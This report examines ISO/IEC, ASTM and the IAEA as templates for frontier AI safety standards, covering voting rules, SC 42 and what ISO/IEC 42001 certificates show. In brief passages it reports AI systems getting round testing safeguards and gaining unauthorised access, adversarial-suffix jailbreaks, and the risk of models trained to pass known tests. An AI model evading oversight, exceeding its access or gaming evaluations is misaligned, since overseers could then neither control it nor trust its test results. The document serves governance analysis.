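# Existing International Standards Bodies as Models for AI Safety Standards: ISO, ASTM and the IAEA

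## What standards bodies do, and what is asked of one for AI

A standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards bodies write and publish standards under fixed rules about who may join and vote. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on computing and AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, covers steel, fuels, toys, light aircraft and much else. Unlike ISO and ASTM, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has governments as its members. It publishes safety standards for nuclear installations and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons.

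Governments and AI companies are now asking for international safety standards for frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Existing standards bodies are discussed both as candidates to do this work and as templates for new institutions. A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions and distinguishes them from two less ambitious approaches, applying existing institutions to AI unchanged and adapting them. The review cautions that states today often prefer to extend existing institutions, and that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations can underestimate how much international politics has changed since those organisations were founded.

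### Four jobs under one name

The phrase "an international standards body for AI" covers four separate jobs: writing the standard, making it binding, checking whether developers comply, and responding when they do not. Making it binding is a separate job because a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

Few organisations do all four. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others, and it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. The IAEA's inspectors check whether states meet their duties, but those duties come from agreements the states have signed, and the UN Security Council decides the heaviest penalties. People who want "an ISO for AI" mostly want good technical documents, while people who want "an IAEA for AI" mostly want inspectors, so the two proposals are not really rivals.

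*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), an early argument for using the existing bodies, depends on this division of labour. It proposed that international standards bodies bring experts to agreement and spread the result, while other institutions enforce standards that are voluntary only in name. It noted that standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. This is good evidence of reach but much weaker evidence of compliance, because a regulator cannot judge from the number of countries how well any one firm follows the practices.

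### How a standard comes to bind

The simplest route is a purchase contract that requires the supplier to meet a named standard. A supplier that falls short is then in breach. The supplier normally owes this duty only to the buyer, so an injured third party may have no claim under the contract.

Governments can use procurement in the same way. A ministry can buy only from suppliers that comply with a standard. This is not regulation, because a company can decline to bid, but most of the industry may comply anyway if the state is a large enough customer.

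A law can refer to a standard in several ways. The legislature may cite a specific dated edition, which makes the duty clear but leaves the law outdated when the standards body publishes a new one. It may cite whichever edition is current, which keeps the law up to date but lets an unelected organisation change part of it. Or it may keep the standard voluntary and treat companies that follow it as complying with the law. A company that uses another method must then prove that its method is good enough.

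Treaties bind states, which then have to impose the duties on their own companies through national law. Some treaties also let an international organisation adopt standards that bind its members without new ratification.

Cihon also describes pressure from the market, where customers and trading partners come to expect a standard that no law requires. He notes that this pressure does little for standards on fundamental research or other work far from a sale. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because a company can train a model and use it internally for months before the model has any customers who could insist on a standard.

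### Ways of checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The cheapest form is self-declaration, in which the maker tests its own product, signs a statement and keeps the records. This works well enough where a false statement is easy to expose afterwards and the law punishes it.

In independent certification, an outside body examines a product or organisation and states in writing that it meets the standard. The company usually chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. A reader of the certificate also needs to know what the standard covers, because some standards concern the product itself and others concern only how a company manages its work.

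An accreditation body, often one per country, examines whether certifiers, laboratories and inspectors are competent, and can withdraw its recognition of them. Accreditation bodies also examine one another, which gives a buyer in Brazil some reason to trust a certificate from South Korea. These examinations do not assess any particular product.

State inspectors have the legal power to enter a company's premises, demand records and take samples, whether or not the company agrees. They need expertise that governments often struggle to hire. An international inspectorate also needs the consent of the state whose territory it enters.

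### Why trade law favours international standards

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* gives the label "international standard" weight in national law. The agreement separates voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations, although *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* finds the definition of a standard unclear enough to cause regulatory uncertainty. Under Article 2.4, a member that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. The member is exempt if the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, such as national security or the protection of human health. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves one of the agreement's listed aims and follows an international standard is presumed, unless rebutted, not to create an unnecessary obstacle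 to trade.

This is a strong reason to care who writes the first international standard on AI testing, but it has limits. The agreement does not oblige any country to regulate AI. It covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which a different WTO agreement covers. Governments also disagree about which bodies count as international, which matters a good deal to ASTM.

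### What safety standards for frontier models would cover

Some of the shared vocabulary dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on severe risks. Examples included models that could evade human oversight or help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. One aim was to set common capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra precautions. The law firm Freshfields noted that the signatories meant to develop their proposals before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

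A threshold is useful only if a test can show whether a model has crossed it. The Seoul signatories turned for this to the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. The institutes were to share evaluation data and work towards interoperable guidelines for safety testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. With such guidelines, a regulator in one country could use a test result from another without repeating all the testing.

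Standards would also have to cover protections against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A standard for these protections has to specify how hard testers try to get around them. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) gives the example of adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that a user adds to a prompt to get past a language model's restrictions. A protection that works against ordinary questions may fail against such suffixes.

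Security is a separate subject and concerns theft. A frontier model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model with its protections removed. The last subject is incident reports, for which Wallin and Reddie see two uses. Other governments can learn from a report that a system has malfunctioned, so that they do not mistake an accident for an attack, and other developers whose systems share the weakness can learn of it. Wallin and Reddie use the IAEA's emergency notification system as one template.

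Such standards are hard to write because of what Wallin and Reddie call the "specification problem", the difficulty of turning a broad goal into precise rules that a tester can apply. They are more hopeful about cooperation between rivals, because they think a developer or a state can share its testing methods without revealing how it trained the system. This is a good argument for most tests, but it is weaker when the test itself contains dangerous knowledge.

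At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they examine, measure and reduce the risk of misuse, without waiting for a common standard, Mobile World Live reported. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly criticizes the field as a whole because many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

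### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an appeal that President Alexander Stubb had launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests.

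1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
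3. UN member states should start from the international mechanisms they already have and consider founding a new institution. It would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This covers the writing of standards fully and the other three jobs only in part. The signatories use the word "mandatory" in a request to companies. A company can promise to test, but only a law, or at least a contract, can make the test mandatory, and the signatories named neither. An institution could "enable verification" by publishing test methods or recognising competent evaluators, without inspecting anyone. When a model crosses a threshold, the response is a meeting, with no penalty. The number of institutions is also open, and in the accompanying announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland,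 2026), Stubb spoke of international bodies in the plural.

The launch list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Norway and Finland, it included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, the technology journalist Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 2 November the number was about 30, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) on the Slovak news site Teraz.sk.

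As of 22 September, Stanciuc reported, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Their absence matters more than the growth. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, so rules that only the signatories adopted would reach those companies mainly through sales in the signatories' markets. Most of the six still appear willing to discuss the subject, since all but China are on the list of Seoul signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

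Some of the absent governments have since acted on their own. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, and on 12 November Britain and Norway signed a letter of intent to work together on model testing and coordinate more closely on international standards. The letter is non-binding, as Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reported, and does not endorse the Call. France issued its own text, the Paris Call, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

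### One rule through the four jobs

For example, a rule might require a developer, before releasing a model, to test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The Seoul signatories had already named this danger, describing a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors.

Whoever writes the standard has to define "meaningfully" in terms a laboratory can measure. They must specify who is being helped, such as a trained biologist or a beginner, and what the model is compared with, such as a search engine or last year's models. One method is to put expert-written questions to the model, which is quick but measures knowledge more than practical success. Another is to give the model to one group of people, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. This comes closer to the real concern but is slow and expensive. The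 drafters must also decide whether testers switch off the model's protections, how much effort testers put into drawing out hidden abilities, and when a modified model needs a new test. Part of the standard may have to stay confidential, because a published set of questions could guide an attacker, and a developer could train its model to do well on them.

To make the rule binding, a cloud company could require the test in its contracts with developers, a government could refuse to buy untested models, or a legislature could forbid their release. A treaty could commit many states to pass the same law, which would leave a developer fewer places to go to avoid it.

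The only check could be the developer's own published summary. An independent evaluator would do better, but would need access to the model before release, probably in a version without safeguards, and biologists whom both the company and the government trust. An accreditation body could confirm that the evaluator is competent. Alternatively, a state laboratory could run the test itself.

The rule as stated requires only a test, so a developer breaks it by skipping the test or doing it badly, but not by testing properly, finding that its model is dangerous and releasing it anyway. The standard, or the law behind it, needs a further clause that forbids release above a threshold until adequate protections are in place. Fines and the loss of a certificate can follow a breach, but they achieve less once a developer has put a model's weights on the internet for download, because no authority can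 recall the copies.

### What to ask of each body

The same questions apply to a private association in Pennsylvania and to an agency of governments in Vienna.

- Who belongs, and who votes? Members may be countries, companies or individual experts. For AI it matters especially whether the United States and China both take part, and whether the developers who understand the models can outvote everyone else.
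- What makes the body's standards binding, and on whom? A duty on a state reaches a developer only if the state acts on it.
- Who checks compliance, with what access, and who pays for the work? An evaluator who sees only a finished, protected model can miss what the biological-weapons test is meant to find.
- What follows a breach, and who decides? The loss of a certificate, a fine, a ban from a market and a referral to the Security Council are very different threats.
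- How fast can the body write a standard and revise it? The Seoul signatories gave themselves less than a year to work out proposals for shared thresholds. More than two years after that summit, the leaders behind the Call were still asking governments to develop common standards, and in the meantime developers had released several generations of models.

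## ISO and IEC, where countries vote on voluntary standards

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations in Geneva. Their members are national bodies, one per country in each organisation. China's member is a government agency, while the United States is represented by a private association, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Companies cannot join or vote, so an AI developer that wants to shape a standard has to work through the national body of a country where it operates, usually by placing staff on the committee that decides that country's position.

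Under *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), each national body chooses whether to be a participating member, an observing member or neither on each technical committee. Participating members must vote on every draft and contribute to meetings. If they fail to vote and ignore a reminder, they become observers. Observers receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. However, every national body may vote at the two main ballots, even if its country has taken no part in the committee's work.

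Small working groups of experts draft the standards. The participating members nominate these experts, who act in a personal capacity. A British academic can therefore argue in the working group for a clause that Britain later votes against. Working groups decide by consensus and leave formal votes to the national bodies.

Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. Those in category A, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), may attend committee meetings, nominate experts and propose new standards, but they have no vote. A liaison must be a non-profit, so a company that sells AI models could use this route only through an association.

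### From proposal to publication

A standard starts as a proposal. Participating members have 12 weeks to vote on it, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of them must also commit experts to the work. This second condition stops projects that have enough votes but too few countries willing to work on them.

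The working group then writes a draft, and the committee normally circulates it for comment for at least eight weeks, sometimes in several rounds. The chair judges when the members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues. Consensus does not require unanimity. The chair must try to resolve a sustained objection, but may record it and carry on.

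The enquiry draft then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. If it passes and needs no technical changes, ISO or IEC publishes it directly. Otherwise the working group revises it, and a final draft usually goes out for a six-week vote in which members can only accept or reject the text.

The ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks at their normal minimum lengths. A project that takes every permitted short cut needs only 20 weeks of voting, so most of the time goes on drafting and answering comments. Since 5 October 2026, every project has had to reach approval within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, with one possible extension of up to a year for an international standard (ISO, 2026).

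### A vote that passes one test and fails the other

To pass each of the two main ballots, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

Suppose a committee has 45 participating members, of whom five abstain, and 12 other national bodies also vote. All the objectors give technical reasons.

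| | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 30 | 10 | 75% in favour: passes the first test |
| Other national bodies | 7 | 5 | no separate test |
| All votes | 37 | 15 | 28.8% against: fails the second test |

The draft fails, although three-quarters of the participating members that voted were in favor. If three of the five outside objectors had sent no technical comments, their votes would not be counted. The draft would then pass, with 12 negative votes out of 49, or 24.5%.

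A draft can also fail only the first test. If 26 participating members vote in favour and 14 against, support among them is 65%, which is too low. The draft would still fail if 20 other countries all voted yes, even though only 23% of all votes would then be negative.

A country that votes for a standard has no duty to adopt it. National bodies may republish the text as a national standard, and the European standards bodies have adopted some ISO/IEC texts on AI.

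### SC 42, the AI subcommittee

ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, since 1987. Cihon credits it with some 3,000 standards, on subjects from the JPEG image format to data security. In 2017 the two organisations set up a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. ANSI provides its secretariat. Its chair is an American, Wael William Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

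SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards, according to an archived ISO page. By 2025 it had 45 participating members and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Counts of its output differ. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a shop's catalogue page, listed 45 published standards in spring 2026, while ISO credited the subcommittee with 59 that contribute to the UN's development goals.

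Records from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) give some idea of who drafts the standards. In late 2024 the heads of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. A 2020 list of editors covers 11 projects. Britons edited four, Germans two and French editors two, and India, Japan and China had one each. The United States, the country with the chair and the secretariat, had no editors on the list. The list does not name employers, and nationality alone shows little about whose interests an editor serves.

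Much of the early work produced vocabulary, guidance on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. Standards on testing came later. One series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their inputs change. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing AI systems in general. Part 8 of that series, still in preparation in late 2025, is about judging the quality of generative AI that responds to prompts. It includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

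This is a start on frontier risks. SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on the controllability of automated AI systems in 2021 and one on human oversight in 2023. These come closest to the Seoul signatories' concern about models that evade their operators. But none of the projects that ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists from SC 42's meetings up to 2023 sets a capability threshold or a test for help with biological weapons, or covers the theft of model weights. A developer could follow every standard on that list and still have no agreed way to tell whether its next model is too dangerous to release.

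### The case for using ISO and IEC

When Cihon argued in 2019 for working through existing standards bodies, SC 42 was a year old and had only a few preliminary projects. His argument starts from the reasons companies have to follow a standard. Companies adopt some standards without any pressure because they benefit from following them. Phone manufacturers, for example, use a common protocol because a phone is worth more if it can call every other phone. Most AI safety standards, like pollution standards, instead limit harm to third parties, and a company gains by ignoring them unless somebody enforces them.

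Cihon thought ISO and IEC were better placed for such standards than the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), although IEEE's AI work was further along at the time. Governments already cited ISO standards in regulation, and he found no comparable mandates for IEEE standards. ISO also had experience with standards that impose real costs, such as ISO 14001 on environmental management. Certifying a single facility to ISO 14001 could cost over $100,000, and the standard had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017.

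ISO 14001 spread good practice among middling firms but left the larger environmental problems unsolved, and he expected AI standards to be a partial solution too. He also saw a benefit that needs no enforcement. If a laboratory publicly commits to a specific standard, its rivals learn something about how it works without seeing its research, which may make laboratories less anxious about what their rivals are doing.

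He urged the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, to become a liaison, and it now is one. He also urged the leading laboratories, which were then conspicuously absent, to learn how standards bodies work and to take part. Six years later, interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were still largely absent.

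### Whether these bodies can standardise the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work in competing institutions. Their test case was fairness in large language models. Most interviewees thought international standards could help, and they respected the established bodies' procedures. But most of the AI standards had few adopters, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. Several interviewees doubted whether technical committees could settle questions of value. One noted that applying a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in selection would be illegal in Britain.

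Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should standardise "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones alone. They separate standards, which guide rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. A standard for a shipping container can contain everything a manufacturer needs, but a standard for evaluating a language model cannot be as complete, because the test methods change faster than a committee can agree on them. AI safety institutes and industry consortia should therefore write the specifications, while ISO and IEC supply the general framework.

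They also consider replacing the old bodies, as happened with the internet, where engineers preferred the newer Internet Engineering Task Force to ISO. They reject the comparison because companies had to agree on internet protocols for their computers to communicate, while nothing similar forces them to agree on safety. Cihon distinguishes two kinds of standard for the same reason.

This is a persuasive division of labour, but fairness is an imperfect stand-in for catastrophic risk, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents all of advanced AI. Countries disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair but hardly disagree that a model should not help a terrorist make a pathogen, so the objection about values is much weaker for catastrophic risk. The objection about speed is stronger, because the relevant abilities can change with each new model. The need for secrecy is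 also greater, since it hardly arises in fairness testing.

MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, is already trying something close to this arrangement. It develops open benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. MLPerf measures performance and AILuminate measures safety. MLCommons takes part in SC 42's technical work as a category A liaison. By late 2025, two parts of the testing series, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cited its benchmarks. It was also contributing to part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, which gives guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001.

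The advantage of citing MLCommons' benchmarks is that the consortium can update them without a vote of 45 countries. But MLCommons says the two standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, so a developer can follow either standard with a different benchmark, and the citations set no minimum score. The benchmarks are also public, which suits ordinary safety testing much better than tests for weapons knowledge.

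### Speed, and the faster routes

Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that the procedures are poorly suited to cutting-edge AI, since an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. SC 42's record supports this. In October 2021 it agreed to ballot a project on unwanted bias in machine learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. The resulting document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, came out in 2024. By then ChatGPT had been public for more than a year, and Roberts and Ziosi question how far the text applies to language models. In April 2022 SC 42 agreed to ballot another project, on verifying and validating AI systems. The standard on that subject, ISO/IEC 42119-3, reached the publication stage about three and a half years later.

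Defenders of the system point to its faster ways of publishing documents. A committee may publish a technical specification while a subject is still developing, after a single eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority. To meet an urgent market need, it may issue a publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority and lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. Both types of specification may contain requirements, and competing specifications on the same subject can coexist.

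The faster routes save less time than one would expect from their rules. TS 12791 took more than two years even though it was a technical specification, because a short ballot does not speed up the drafting.

Adopting a finished document from outside saves more time. In October 2026, ISO and IEC replaced their fast-track procedures with a single "Adoption Process", in which an existing text can go straight to the enquiry vote. Roberts and Ziosi had warned that the fast-track routes risked corporate capture because they involved less scrutiny, and the new process does not remove that danger. If comments show that an adopted text needs immediate changes, the adoption stops or the text goes back through the ordinary procedure. Members are in effect voting on a compromise that others negotiated. This is acceptable for a test method that several independent laboratories have already used, but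 much less so for a safety framework that one group of companies wrote for itself.

### Who can afford to take part

Some large technology companies place experts on several countries' national committees at once, according to interviewees. Each committee helps form its country's position, and each country has one vote, so a company with offices in ten countries can press the same view ten times. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

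The rules do offer some protection. Chairs and working group leaders must set aside their national positions, and a committee may limit how many experts each country sends. SC 42's liaisons include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. ISO and IEC ask committees to treat a liaison's comments like those of a national body, so a consumer group can expect an answer to its objections. But it still cannot vote, and it needs someone with the time to write them.

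Time is a bigger obstacle to participation than meeting fees, because hosts are not allowed to charge participants and should offer remote access where they can. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain, leaving others to decide. Pilot projects in the United States and Britain gather comments on drafts from people outside the committees, but some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation gives real influence. Wider participation has also caused problems, as new members who could not attend regularly have reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

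Established technology companies may therefore have too much influence over frontier safety standards, while some of the developers that know the most capable models best contribute little. A rule that limited all corporate experts equally would reduce the established companies' influence, but it would also lead those developers to contribute even less.

Reading the standards can also cost money, because ISO and IEC hold the copyright and sell most of them. A small developer or a researcher may have to buy a document just to find out what good practice is. This is a more serious problem when a law relies on the standard, because people should be able to read the rules that apply to them. At its April 2023 meeting in Berlin, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI concepts and terminology free. Definitions are the easiest thing to give away, but the case for free access is at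 least as strong for requirements and test methods.

### Blocs of countries

Cihon expected AI standards to become more contentious, as telecommunications standards had. Governments want the international standard to resemble their own so that their companies avoid the cost of changing. Each country has one vote, so the obvious tactic is to recruit allies.

The voting thresholds make it easier to block a standard than to impose one. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, so if 40 participating members vote and no other country does, 11 objectors can stop it. The United States or China would need ten partners to do this, and either might find them.

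The main safeguard is that objectors must give technical reasons. If a comment is not clearly technical, the committee's officers take it up with the national body and can refer the dispute to a higher board. This prevents crude political votes, but, as Cihon concedes, a skilled delegation can usually find a technical argument for the outcome it prefers. Several versions of a standard may be technically sound yet favour different countries' industries.

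One advantage of SC 42 is that the United States and China both already take part. An American chairs the subcommittee, and a Chinese expert leads one of its main working groups. Neither government had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models when it appeared, so SC 42 has broader participation than newer initiatives. It may keep that participation partly because its standards are voluntary. A body that could bind its members would probably face harder bargaining over every clause.

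### The ITU, where governments are the members

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose member states are represented by their governments, but its technical standards carry no more legal weight than ISO's. It calls these standards "Recommendations", and they are voluntary until a state writes them into national law. Companies and universities can also join the technical work, but without the standing of member states.

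The ITU's AI standards mostly cover the use of AI in communication networks, its own field, alongside work on health. Cihon left the ITU out of his analysis because of its narrower scope. The ITU, ISO and IEC have jointly announced an AI standards summit, to be held in Seoul in December 2025, and a shared database of AI standards (The Auditor, 2024). For frontier safety, the ITU's direct access to ministries is useful for spreading a finished standard, but the ITU has no evident advantage in writing one.

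### What ISO and IEC would need to change

The easiest change to make is faster revision. A committee can already revise a standard at any time without a new proposal ballot, but the revised text must still go through drafting and at least one full vote. ISO/IEC also allow a maintenance agency for documents that need frequent changes. This is a small designated group that updates the content under powers the organisations' management boards specifically grant it. An AI standard could keep the general method in the main text and leave the list of approved tests to such an agency. Members would have to trust a few specialists with commercially important decisions, so the agency would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

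Independent experts need funding. Roberts and Ziosi propose small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, and found few examples of such funding. Continuity matters as much as the amount, because a grant for one meeting achieves very little given the 18 months that a newcomer needs. Governments could fund the posts through their national bodies. Alternatively, ISO could run a common fund, which would make the experts less dependent on the government whose position they may want to criticise.

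Confidential evidence is harder to accommodate. Working group papers go to registered experts from many countries, and enquiry drafts go to every national body. This openness is useful in most fields, but a committee judging a test of whether AI models help people make biological weapons needs some evidence that the test separates dangerous models from safe ones. That evidence may include dangerous questions and developers' secrets. AI safety institutes could examine the material and report only how well the test performed. Roberts and Ziosi see their current ties to the standards bodies as weak, and ISO's published list of SC 42's liaisons includes none of the institutes.

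Some ISO standards set a modest precedent for keeping part of a system outside the published text. They describe how to issue unique identifiers, while a designated registration authority assigns them and keeps the register. Institutes could similarly hold confidential test questions under a published method. However, outsiders would have to take the quality of secret questions largely on trust, whereas anyone can check whether two identifiers clash.

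The last change concerns what the standards require. A process requirement might oblige a developer to assess risks, name a responsible manager and keep records. A company can do all of this well and still release a dangerous model. Under their own rules, ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible, which for a frontier model would mean a limit on a measured result. Roberts and Ziosi would have ISO and IEC standardize only processes for now, and they are right that a limit agreed too early could soon be obsolete or wrong.

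As a workable compromise, ISO and IEC could settle how to measure the help a model gives with biological weapons. A legislature could set the limit in law, because how much help to tolerate is a political judgement about acceptable risk.

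## ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best known of SC 42's standards. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a company that trains frontier models can hold certificates to the same standard. It has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, which lets a company that already follows either standard add AI to its existing routines.

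### What the standard requires

An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers then write an AI policy. ISO/IEC 42001 requires this policy to suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the system (ISO/IEC, 2023). The managers must also provide resources and assign responsibilities.

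The organisation then sets its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its risks against them and decides how to treat each one. NIST, the US government's standards agency, compared a final draft of the standard with its own AI risk framework and matched the clauses on these steps to the practice of managing risk according to the organisation's "risk tolerance".

A separate impact assessment covers the effects on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), the companion guidance, includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a developer that follows it has an obvious place to address biological weapons.

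The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 of them under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). They cover areas such as roles, data, transparency and suppliers. The organisation need not use them all, and it may add its own. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including or leaving out each control. In a note to the definition of a control, ISO/IEC warn that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

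Finally, the organisation monitors the system, carries out internal audits and reports the results to its managers. When it finds that it has not met a requirement, it must deal with both the failure and its cause.

A company that follows the standard has named someone responsible for AI risk and recorded what it decided and why, which helps an investigator after an accident. But the certificate concerns the company's process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it does not certify that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that it does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

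There is a reasonable case for certifying organisations anyway, because their procedures change more slowly than language models do. Models change constantly, and people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought a certificate for a model might soon lose its value.

### How a certified developer could release a dangerous model

Suppose a developer applies its management system to its next model. In the risk assessment, the developer lists the risk that the model could help someone make biological weapons. Under the developer's criteria, this risk is acceptable if the model scores below expert biologists on a set of written questions. The model scores below them, the responsible manager approves the release, and the company files the results.

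The certifier's auditors read the files and interview the staff. They find that the company has followed its procedures and recorded its decisions, so it gets its certificate. An independent laboratory then runs the more demanding test with two groups of beginners, and those who have the model's help get much further with the stand-in task. The model has failed the biological-weapons test, but the certificate remains valid because the developer has broken none of its own rules.

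A good auditor might well ask why the company thought written questions were enough. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on biological assistance that the auditor could use to judge the company's choice, so it is easier to object to a missing assessment than to a poor one.

A certificate also covers only the part of an organization within the management system's scope. A developer could certify the division that sells its models and leave out the research teams that use more capable ones internally. ISO/IEC define "top management" in such a case as the people who run the part within the scope, so the certificate would not show that the chief executive had any role. Certificates typically last three years, with annual audits in between, but a frontier developer may release several models between two audits.

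Certification audits can catch some failures. If a developer skipped its own test, or released a model that exceeded the developer's limit without following its procedure for such decisions, auditors should record a failure to meet the standard, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Certification would be more useful if a law set the limit, because the company's policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements. Auditors could then examine how the company ensures it stays below a limit it did not choose.

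### Who checks the certifier

ISO and IEC leave certification to others, so a developer hires a certifier, usually a commercial firm. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes a typical sequence. The company StackAware did its own risk and impact assessments, chose its own treatments, and hired Schellman to certify the system once it was ready.

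The accreditation body (UKAS in Britain, COFRAC in France) checks the certifier, the certifier checks the management system, and the developer checks the model. A customer who relies on the certificate is therefore three steps removed from the model.

SC 42 also wrote ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. Published in July 2025, it adds to the general requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it as the basis for assessing certifiers.

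Some of its rules protect independence. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. These rules stop a firm from assessing its own work, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays for the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists this source of income as a potential threat to impartiality.

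Auditors must also have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must know the client's technology and be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. These requirements are a sensible minimum for examining procedures, but they do not equip auditors to judge whether an experiment on pathogen design was sound. A certifier of a frontier developer would need to bring in specialists for that.

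Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and decide whether it can do the audit properly without it. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. The rule is good in principle, but a certifier that refuses to proceed too readily may lose the client to a competitor.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so a developer that puts an "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" badge on a model misuses the certificate.

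Several large developers hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several companies, and the narrower products Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. A customer cannot learn from an announcement like Anthropic's which models and teams the system includes, so the customer needs the scope on the certificate and preferably the statement of applicability.

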